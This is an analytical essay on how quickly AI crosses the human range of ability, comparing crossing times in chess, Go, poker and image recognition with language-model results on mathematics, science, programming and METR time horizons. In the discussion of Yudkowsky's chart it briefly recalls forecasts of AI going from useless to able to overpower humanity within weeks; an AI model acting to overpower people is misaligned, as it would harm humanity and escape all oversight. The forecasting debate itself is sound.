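Training is a serious problem for the comparison. Most people a thousand years ago couldn't read, so they would have scored zero on any written test, though not because their brains were worse. Successful Putnam entrants have often practised similar problems for years. Selection also complicates the figures. Researchers and Putnam entrants are already better than average at their subjects, so the whole population must vary more than they do. But Putnam problems are very hard, and an entrant who scores zero may still know far more mathematics than most people.

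Output can also exaggerate differences in ability. Suppose a research project has eight stages and a scientist's output is the product of how well each one goes. Someone who is a third better at every stage will produce nearly ten times as much. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on simpler abilities that have natural units. He found that, leaving out the rarest extremes, the best people were typically only two or three times as good as the worst.

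These findings are compatible, and together they make it hard to convert a tenfold difference in output into years of AI development. If AI also improved by a third at each of the eight stages, its output would rise as much as the scientist's, so AI may need only a modest improvement at each stage to cross a wide range of human output.

These tasks also don't show how the human range compares with the distance from chimps to people. A chimp would score zero on the Putnam, but so would most adults. AI Impacts says no general measure of performance works for every kind of mind. It relies partly on evidence that computers took decades to get from weak to outstanding human play in several board games.

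### Most of the ladder inside the human range

The record in board games changed Alexander's mind in 2017. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he looks for something that could make the human range so wide. He accepts that mutations would make people vary, but they don't explain how the gap between an average person and Einstein could be at all comparable to the gap between a mouse and an average person.

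He considers the possibility that people play chess with brains built for other things. He imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it runs very slowly despite the powerful hardware. Weak chess players might be using their brains in the same roundabout way, while masters use more of the brain's power directly. But driving uses the abilities to see and move that brains evolved for, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

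Alexander also considers whether a computer might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. He thinks this is true, but finds it surprising that the average lands inside the human range so often.

His remaining explanation is that the true spacing resembles his "zoological IQ", on which a chimp scores 20 and Einstein 200. On this scale, someone with a quarter of Einstein's ability would still be far ahead of any chimp. Of the 190 points between a mouse and Einstein, 150 are between the village idiot and Einstein. An AI project that took five years to reach chimp level would need another 45 to match Einstein at the same pace.

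Alexander's main measurement in support of this is brain volume. In a sample of 46 European-American men, volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimps' brains are between 275 and 500 cubic centimetres, so the smallest of the men's brains was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimp's. Alexander calls the two gaps about the same, but the gap among the men is only 58 to 82 per cent of the gap to a chimp. It is smaller still as a ratio, which is a better way to compare sizes when considering growth in computing power. The largest of the men's brains was 1.4 times the size of the smallest, and the smallest was 2.1 to 3.8 times the size of a chimp's.

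A bigger difficulty is that brain volume is a poor guide to a person's intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a correlation between volume and test scores of 0.276 among 18,426 UK Biobank participants, and correlations of 0.24 to 0.39 from meta-analyses. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites earlier results of 0.177 and 0.19 for the short reasoning test alone. A correlation of 0.276 means volume accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in scores. Men also have considerably larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence.

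In a sample of 46 people, the largest and smallest values are usually about 4.4 standard deviations apart. With a correlation of 0.276, we should expect the man with the largest brain to score about 18 IQ points more than the man with the smallest, which is far less than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander argues that most harmful mutations make brains less efficient without making them smaller, so volume understates how much people vary. That may well be true, but then the width of the range depends on differences in efficiency, which we can't measure by brain volume.

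His analogy with whales has a similar weakness. He says that two kinds of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do, and suggests that people may be to intelligence what whales are to size. The whales differ more only if we subtract one size from the other instead of dividing. An elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as a bacterium, while one blue whale is at most a few times as heavy as another.

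The zoological IQ is also awkward for anyone who uses it to defend the slow timeline. By the dates given earlier, evolution took about 73 million years to cover the ten points from mouse to chimp, then seven million to cover the eighty points from chimp to average human, which is about eighty times as fast. Alexander concludes that if this scale is right, intelligence must be easy to increase once a mind is general enough. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admits that this didn't fit the AI of 2017, when each better chess program or self-driving car took a lot of work.

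A defender of the slow timeline would have to explain why AI should improve steadily through the part of the scale where evolution sped up so much. Christiano's view that selection began to favour different traits could explain this, since AI developers needn't make such a change.

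## How long did AI take to cross the human range in games and vision?

In several games, AI has already gone from playing like a weak human to playing better than the best humans, and the dates are a more direct test of Alexander's timelines than biology is. On the rescaled timeline, AI takes five years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, and the last step, from the average human to Einstein, takes only one year. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two decades.

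Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts later dated more of these crossings. The table also includes limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from a separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Dates | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, rated 800 | Above the highest human rating | 1957–2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Able to beat novices | Level with the world champion | about 1956–1994 | about 38 years |
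| Go | Beginner, ranked 30 kyu | Better than the top-ranked player | before 1987–2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game | Strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 21 years |
| Limit hold'em poker | Better than average | Unbeatable | 1997–2015 | 18 years |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below a specialist | About level with specialists | 1996–2016 | 20 years |

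### Where the crossings start and end

Chess has the best data because players have ratings. In the Elo system, a player with a lead of *d* points should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d* / 400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points therefore means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800, an average player at 1500 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, at 2882. The crossing starts in 1957 with what may have been the first complete chess program. The roboticist Hans Moravec rated a program of that year at about 800, though he gave no source. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one short match doesn't make a player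 stronger overall. If the crossing ended with that match, it would have taken forty years.

The starting dates for the other games are also rough. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts in 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television. According to a later history, the program could easily beat novices. It was certainly past beginner level by 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs had passed beginners by 1987. Early programs seldom entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. For StarCraft, a computer game in which players build armies and fight in real time, Korzekwa (2020) relies on private conversations with people who write programs to play it. They thought a program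 could have beaten a new player as early as the year the game came out.

Some of the end points fall short of "better than the best human". In 1994 the draughts program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. It never beat him in a match. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the StarCraft professional MaNa in 2018, but he had finished only about 13th in that year's championship circuit. They also played StarCraft II, while the crossing began in the original StarCraft. In 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* still listed beating the best StarCraft II players, using only video of the screen, as a milestone for researchers to forecast.

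The date when AI passed the best human player is more certain for Go. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version could win 89 out of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that the October version must have been better than Ke Jie if the May version would have beaten him in more than 11 per cent of games.

The best human performance also changes over time. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a very strong Go program to judge the moves human experts played from 1950 to 2021. Their play improved little before AlphaGo and substantially afterwards.

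### The two vision tasks

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, a program made five guesses per photograph from a thousand categories and scored a point if one was right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) uses an untrained and a trained human baseline. The untrained baseline comes from its researcher and a few friends, five people in all, who scored between 74 and 89 per cent, with a median of 81. AlexNet, a neural network, beat that median in 2012 with about 85 per cent. For the trained baseline, two people studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images, and the better of them scored 94.9 per cent. A program did slightly better in 2015.

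*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1 per cent as average human performance. It doubles the figure to define a beginner and halves it to define superhuman performance, so the crossing lasts from 2013 to 2017. Both estimates are short, but neither includes a real champion, because people don't compete at image classification. The range also partly reflects knowledge. An untrained person can see the dog in a picture, and human mistakes on ImageNet come mostly from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category is on the list.

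*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, by Johnson, includes no beginner level and starts with a 1996 program that was already close to specialist level at detecting the eye disease. That program caught 88 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 84 per cent of healthy patients, while specialists averaged 82 and 95 per cent. In 2016 a Google program reached 97.5 and 93.4 per cent. Johnson says this progress took about ten years, but the dates on the page are twenty years apart.

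Even the end point is doubtful, because the programs weren't all tested on the same patients. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven later programs on images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs caught between 51 and 86 per cent of cases, and most did no better than human graders. We can learn very little from this case about the width of the human range.

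### Eighteen years, six months or over thirty years

Go was Alexander's main historical example of a takeoff that would leave people little time. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he describes a moderate takeoff in which AI shows some abilities like a young child's by 2047, is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065, and is far smarter than Einstein in 2066. He got these dates by adding fifty years to the history of computer Go.

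In 1997 a program called Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on equal terms, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander concludes that programs went from worse than children to better than anyone in "eighteen years", and from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion in "six months". (From 1997 to 2016 is nineteen years, and the passage says twenty where he quotes it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*.)

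Grace's figure of over thirty years comes from the same history, but she starts with a human beginner, whom programs had passed by 1987. Alexander's longer period starts with a child of unstated strength. Each handicap stone offsets roughly one rank, so the match suggests that Handtalk was no more than about eleven ranks below that child, but it doesn't show where either of them stood in the human range.

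Go programs were already very near the top of the human range when the six months began. By 2012 the program Zen had beaten a leading professional, Masaki Takemiya, with a four-stone head start. The last stage took programs from just below professional level to champion, which is more like going from an ordinary physics professor to Einstein than from an average person to Einstein.

If we instead add fifty years to Grace's dates, AI passes human beginners before 2037 and the best humans in 2067. People would have three decades to watch it improve, though the final stage could still surprise them. The Go record therefore supports Alexander's worry about a rapid finish better than it supports the claim that the human range is narrow.

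### How much can so few cases show?

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of these case studies, was still a stub when Grace last edited it in October 2022. Most of the detailed cases are games, and Grace warned in 2015 that chess, Go, poker and backgammon were similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. She also noted that AI had crossed the human range within a few years on some easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

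The choice of tasks may also bias the record toward slow crossings. A commenter on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* pointed out that people compare themselves with computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest between a person and a spreadsheet, for example. If a machine goes from useless to unbeatable in one step, historians have no long series of matches from which to date the crossing.

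Differences in training are another problem. A commenter on Grace's 2015 post compared people to neural networks that first learn general skills and then train on one task. A chess beginner may have as good a brain as a champion and lack only the years of practice, so the gap in their skill could be wide even if people's general intelligence varied little. The commenter would rather know how long AI takes to cross the range among people with equal training. But Einstein had studied physics for years, so an AI that matched his work would also have to cover some of the gap that comes from training.

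### Calendar time and effort

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how far apart weak and strong humans are in skill, and on how quickly developers increase the resources they put into their programs. For much of this history, they put in very little. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, and the first Go program was part of a student's thesis in 1968.

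*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that computing power, together with the algorithm changes needed to use it, explained at least half of the improvement in each. The computing power used in these fields had grown by 38 to 145 per cent a year since 1990, depending on the field.

That difference alone can greatly change the crossing time. If getting from beginner to champion takes a millionfold increase in computing power, the crossing takes 43 years at 38 per cent annual growth and 15 years at 145 per cent. Spending more or finding better algorithms shortens the time further. In Davidson's model of takeoff, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software quality, computing power per dollar and spending.

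Go may be an example, since its fast finish came with a sudden rise in effort. Zen reached a strong amateur rank in 2011 on a machine with 26 processor cores. According to a commenter on Alexander's essay, AlphaGo used about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, and a large company paid for the research. Better methods also mattered, because a later version of AlphaGo was stronger and ran on a single machine.

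The time needed also depends on how much each hardware doubling improves play. Grace estimated in 2015 that a chess program gained 30 to 60 Elo points when its hardware doubled. The range from a beginner to Carlsen's record is 2,082 points, which would take 35 to 69 doublings if nothing else improved. At one doubling every 18 months, that is 52 to 104 years. Chess programs crossed the range in 49 years, so better software or bigger machines must have helped.

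She thought doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300 points to a player's chess rating. At that rate, AI would need seven doublings of hardware to cross the human range, which would take just over ten years. Her estimate rests on the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, and on a chess writer's guess about how much intelligence raises a rating. She called the correlations problematic but suggestive. If general AI gained this much from extra hardware, it could cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did.

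### Two other reasons for slow crossings

Unlike his "zoological IQ", Alexander's two remaining explanations don't require a wide range of general intelligence. One, which his Minecraft example illustrates, is that people play chess with brains built for other things. A brain can work out where to move a hand to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Someone who loses a chess game in two moves is playing about as badly as anyone can, even though the human brain is one of the most complex objects known. Calculating prodigies seem able to use more of the brain's power for arithmetic, and some chess masters say they just see patterns on the board.

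Newman (2025) similarly asks in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* whether people are bad at chess. That may be why the free program Stockfish would easily beat even Magnus Carlsen.

If that is right, we can learn little from the slow crossing in chess about abilities that brains evolved to have. Alexander objected that self-driving cars had stalled too, and a commenter replied that their developers, unlike chess programmers, couldn't count on faster chips to solve their problems. The three-year crossing on ImageNet fits Alexander's explanation better, since people evolved to recognise objects. But it supports the explanation only weakly, because so much of the human range on ImageNet consists of knowing the names of dog breeds.

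His other explanation is that a program's abilities may be uneven, with only their average falling in the human range. Even after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people were better than computers at some parts of chess, and a person and a computer together could beat either alone. Alexander was puzzled by how often the average falls in the human range. The point about contests may help explain this, since people lose interest in comparing programs with humans when the average is outside that range.

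AI can also be slow to cross the human range on a task because its abilities are uneven, even if each ability improves quickly. Suppose a task depends equally on ten skills, and AI takes a year to cross the human range in each but starts on a new one only every five years. Its average score then takes 46 years to cross the range. If general intelligence depends on many such skills, AI could take decades to match people overall. Grace made much the same argument in 2015, writing that combining many narrow skills probably wouldn't make general performance change much faster.

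### From average to best in one year

Most of these crossings start with a beginner, but the most striking step on the rescaled timeline starts with the average human. Poker programs took 18 years to get from better than average to unbeatable. In chess, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on a home computer was rated 1631 in 1984, a little above the average player, and programs of that kind passed the human level 21 years later, in 2005. The full step could be longer, because the average chess player is better than the average person, who may hardly play at all. In Go it took at least six years, because Zen was already well above the average player in 2011.

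None of these is close to one year. To shorten a twenty-year crossing to one year through computing power alone, developers would have had to fit twenty years of growth in computing power into one. Where computing power had been growing by 38 per cent a year, it would have had to grow more than 600-fold in that year, and by even more in fields where it was already growing faster. Shortening the crossing to five years would have required much slower growth, about 3.6-fold a year where computing power had been growing by 38 per cent and 36-fold where it had been growing by 145 per cent.

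The cases are therefore good evidence against expecting AI to get from the average human to Einstein in a year just because human brains are alike. They don't rule that out, since general intelligence may vary less than trained skill at games and may improve more with each doubling of computing power. They also don't support the fifty years that the slow timeline allows for the same step, because chess programs took about that long to cover the whole range from beginner to champion, with little funding for much of that time.

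## What have language models shown about crossing the human range?

In 2025 an X user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky, who drew the chart, agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. In his defence, he said that crossing the gap had taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

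Yudkowsky's 7 per cent of 75 years is five years and three months. If we also count from 1950 on Alexander's timelines, AI takes 170 years to reach Einstein on the slow one and spends 70 of them, or 41 per cent, going from village idiot to Einstein. On the rescaled timeline, that step takes five years out of 105, or just under 5 per cent. Yudkowsky's figure is much closer to the rescaled one. But AI hadn't finished crossing the human range in 2025, so his 7 per cent covers only the time spent on it up to then.

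Yudkowsky also said that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him on the subject. He probably meant his disagreement with Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In 2022 Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, and Yudkowsky's figure was about twice Christiano's, so the result favours him by only about two to one. The forecasts were also about when AI would reach a high level, not how long it would take to get there from an ordinary one.

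### Was the chart about time?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, started a public discussion of Yudkowsky's reply. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his circle being wrong about AI. Another participant, Adam Scholl, had taken Yudkowsky's point in 2008 to be that the differences between familiar minds are little guide to how much more intelligent a mind could be, and he didn't see what recent evidence had changed. Shlegeris agreed that this was the essay's argument, and said he had been sloppy to read it as a claim about how much time, effort or money it would take to move up the chart.

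Yudkowsky then replied that Shlegeris's first reading had been right. He was admitting that he had misjudged how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He hadn't changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein. So although his chart has no dates, he had expected AI to cross the human range quickly.

It is harder to establish how short a time Yudkowsky expected the crossing to take. One commenter quoted his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which he expected a sudden local leap in AI ability and defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The commenter also quoted Alexander's description of a hard takeoff, in which an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, by 1 February. Another commenter, who had worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, remembered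 him as predicting that AI would go from almost useless to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. By any of these standards, five years is far too long to fit the prediction. Scholl replied that the old debates were mostly about AI far more advanced than anything that exists, so the fast part may still be to come.

Another commenter had already used the chart to make a forecast in 2023. If GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was about as clever as a chimp, and GPT-4, from 2023, was cleverer than the village idiot, the chart seemed to put Einstein-level AI no more than a year away. On Alexander's rescaled timeline, getting from village idiot to Einstein takes a third as long as getting from chimp to village idiot, while on his slow timeline it takes nearly five times as long. GPT-4 came out 49 months after GPT-2, so the rescaled timeline puts Einstein-level AI in July 2024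 and the slow one puts it in 2042. If AI reached the village idiot's level only with o1, in September 2024, the dates move to July 2026 and 2050.

Nobody claims that a model matched Einstein in July 2024. The idea that one did in July 2026 is harder to dismiss, at least in mathematics. But the calculation behind these dates assumes that GPT-2 resembled a chimp, and it didn't much, since it could write fluent English but couldn't find food. Tests that both people and models have taken are a better way to compare them.

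### From school sums to research problems

Mathematics has the longest series of such tests. *Solving math word problems* (OpenAI, 2021) describes a language model that solved 55 per cent of a set of school word problems in October of that year. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent on the same set.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 harder problems from mathematics contests for older pupils. The best language model solved about 7 per cent. A few people also tried twenty of the problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40 per cent, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist got 90 per cent. Google's model Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with 50 per cent. Two years and three months later, in September 2024, o1 passed the medallist with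 about 95 per cent on a sample of 500 problems.

Those two human scores come from one person each, and the medallist lost marks only through arithmetic errors. A great mathematician and a very good one would both get nearly everything right, so the test can't measure the difference between them. Some of the problems or their solutions may also have been in the models' training data.

The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year. In 2024 a system from Google DeepMind finished one point short of a gold medal. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Only about a tenth of the contestants did that well, and the contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

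FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems commissioned by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that might take a specialist weeks to solve. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026.

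Those scores are from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can't account for much of the rise, because even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 5 per cent of the whole set would have solved less than 9 per cent of the sound ones.

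Nobody seems to have published a human score for Tier 4, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. In 2025 Epoch AI held a contest on a mixture of easier FrontierMath problems, giving about forty people in eight teams four and a half hours. The average team solved 19 per cent of the problems, 35 per cent were solved by at least one team, and a small OpenAI model solved 22 per cent. No single mathematician knows enough different fields to do well on all of Tier 4, so a score of 97.6 per cent is beyond any individual, although somebody knew the answer to each problem before the model saw it.

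Open problems don't have that limitation. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved problem 728 more or less on their own, and that nobody had found an earlier solution. Tao has also warned that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that some have had very little attention. A new proof therefore shows that AI can do original mathematics, but not how it would rank among mathematicians.

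In October 2021, models were just below the level of schoolchildren. They won an olympiad gold three years and nine months later, and were solving nearly all of Tier 4 in just under five years. Counted from June 2022, when Minerva overtook the student who didn't like mathematics, those results took three years and one month and four years and three months, respectively.

### Science, programming and the price of speed

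*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled people from other fields spent half an hour on each question with internet access and scored 34 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Specialists in the right field scored 65 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 had scored about 78 per cent on a selected part of the test, where experts it had recruited scored about 70 per cent.

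Competitive programmers have ratings much like those in chess. OpenAI put GPT-4's rating on the contest site Codeforces at 392, in the bottom 5 per cent of competitors. In December 2024 it put its model o3 at 2727, above all but a few hundred competitors. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved eleven.

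| Test | Lower human mark | AI passes it | Upper human mark | AI passes it | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | Student who doesn't like mathematics | June 2022 | Olympiad gold medallist | September 2024 | 2 years 3 months |
| Mathematics, across two tests | The same student | June 2022 | Gold at a new olympiad | July 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| Science questions (GPQA) | Skilled people from other fields | March 2023 | Specialists | September 2024 | 1 year 6 months |
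| Contest programming | Bottom 5 per cent of competitors | March 2023 | Best university team | September 2025 | 2 years 6 months |

The rise from 392 to 2727 is 2,335 points in 21 months, while chess programs took 49 years to gain about 2,100. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, because they apply the same formula to different groups of people, but the difference in speed is still very large.

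Spending probably explains much of the speed at which language models have moved through the human range. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the computing power behind chess and similar fields grew by 38 to 145 per cent a year. Grace guessed in 2015 that general AI might need seven doublings of hardware to cross the human range in chess. At fourfold growth a year, seven doublings take three and a half years. Better algorithms should shorten that, so her rough guess fits the table better than the history of chess programs does.

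As in chess, much of the variation in human scores on these tests comes from training, and a language model gets the equivalent of years of study in every subject at once. AI could take either more or less time to cover the range among equally educated people.

### Did the models only imitate people?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the chart might still be right about intelligence. In Ruthenis's view, language models quickly reached a roughly human level because developers trained them to imitate human writing. Progress then became very slow for lack of good data, since text by brilliant people is much scarcer than text by ordinary people. The slow stretch would therefore be a side effect of how developers build language models, and weak evidence about a system that worked more like a human mind. Ruthenis still expects such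 a system to cross the human range very quickly.

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, replied that progress had not slowed to a crawl. Performance had risen smoothly with the logarithm of computing power, and if anything the trend had become steeper since developers stopped relying mainly on imitation. Ruthenis answered that Greenblatt was comparing different things. A single training run takes a model from random numbers to something like human ability in months, by computation alone, but each advance after that requires people to find a better method. A third participant suggested that the two agreed about the growth rates but were looking at different spans of time.

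The mathematics results since then favour Greenblatt. If good human writing were the limit, models should have slowed as they approached the level of the best human mathematicians. Instead, they went from solving 5 per cent of Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in fourteen months. They could do this partly because a program can check a mathematical answer. Developers have models attempt a problem many times and reinforce the successful attempts, so nobody has to write out a brilliant solution first. This method is much harder to apply to a business plan or a theory in history. So a version of Ruthenis's argument survives, in which models improve slowly wherever good examples are scarce and nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

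Another commenter proposed that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. Language models know far more than any person but need far more examples to learn something new, which suggests that they are less intelligent than their results imply. If extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does, models that advance mainly by learning more would cross the human range slowly, even if the difference between an idiot's brain and a genius's is tiny.

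In reply, one person questioned whether intelligence is separable from knowledge of how to solve problems. Another pointed out that a person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does. But developers have had little reason to make programs learn from fewer games, because programs can easily play themselves millions of times. Bigger networks also generally learn more from each example, and game-playing networks are perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, which may be ten to a hundred times smaller than a brain.

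Unfamiliar puzzles are a good test of the knowledge explanation. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Knowing facts barely helps. Human test-takers averaged 60 per cent, and every puzzle was solved by at least two people. The best model score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 84.6 per cent in February 2026.

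General knowledge can't easily explain a rise from almost nothing to well above the average person in nine months. Practice could explain part of it, since the format has been public since 2019 and developers can generate any number of similar puzzles for training. And because ordinary people can collectively solve all the puzzles, a perfect score wouldn't distinguish an able person from a genius. The result is strong evidence that models can pass the average person quickly, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how quickly they would get from there to Einstein's level.

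### How reliable does the AI have to be?

All these tests use short, self-contained problems. The research organisation METR tries to measure something closer to work. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes at a given success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate is three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later.

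A worker who fails half the time isn't much use, and the horizons are far shorter at higher success rates. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR assumes that the probability of success on a task of length *t* follows a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*a*),

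where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *a* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *a* is about 0.58. If the same curve holds for very short tasks, the model's horizon at 95 per cent is less than two minutes.

The 80 per cent horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.5 is nearly eleven times its 80 per cent horizon. With a doubling every four months, models would take about fourteen months to go from a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length to 80 per cent, and about two and a half years to go from 50 to 95 per cent. The date given for human-level AI therefore depends on the success rate required, and that choice can move the date by more than the year that the rescaled timeline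 allows between the average human and Einstein. It needn't change how long the crossing takes, because requiring a higher success rate delays the start and the finish together.

With time horizons, too, the apparent speed of progress again depends on the unit. METR's later figures are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If each minute of horizon is a point of intelligence, AI advanced more between those two models than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling is a point, the gain was 1.3 points, which is only a little unusual. The percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by about six points with each doubling, so by that measure the same progress is close to a straight line. None of these units is obviously the right one for "intelligence".

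It is also hard to locate the human range using time horizons. The length of a task depends on who does it, and METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders at some tasks involving METR's code. If horizons doubled every four months, AI would cover that tenfold difference in just over a year. But some differences between people aren't differences in speed. For example, there is no sensible estimate of how many hours an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

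The top of the human range should show in research, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and human researchers also get many rejections. Still, the agents could do the parts of the work that models are usually tested on but failed at the whole task, which includes deciding what to try and judging whether the result is any good.

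Models have also trailed people doing ordinary paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent produced work that a client would accept in 2.5 per cent of cases. Developers have released several generations of models since the paper appeared in October 2025, so the figure is probably out of date. Still, models failed at nearly all of these projects in the same year that they won olympiad gold.

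### When did AI reach the average human?

Language models have reached human level in different years on different tasks, whereas on both of Alexander's timelines AI reaches the average human in a particular year. Models matched children at school word problems around 2022, beat skilled non-specialists at science questions in 2023, and passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the winter of 2025–26. In late 2025 they were still far below human level at freelance work. These dates span a longer period than any crossing in the table above.

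Language models have also passed human levels in a different order from the one a single ladder of ability implies. They won gold at the olympiad about half a year before they beat the average person at coloured-grid puzzles. On Alexander's scales, a system that has passed a very gifted person has already passed the average one, and the scales can't predict anything unless this holds.

In 2023, Yudkowsky told an interviewer that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He explained that it was easier to imagine a system with all the human abilities than one with only some of them.

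Uneven abilities can also make progress look slower near the human level. An AI far below that level succeeds only at the parts of a task that suit it, so its performance depends on its strengths, but as it gets close, its weaknesses become the limit. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and an AI gets nine of them right 99 per cent of the time each and the tenth half the time. It completes the job 46 per cent of the time. Perfecting the nine steps would raise this only to 50 per cent, while getting the tenth right 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 82 per cent. Developers could spend years making large improvements to the nine steps with little effect on the result, then see a jump when they fix the tenth.

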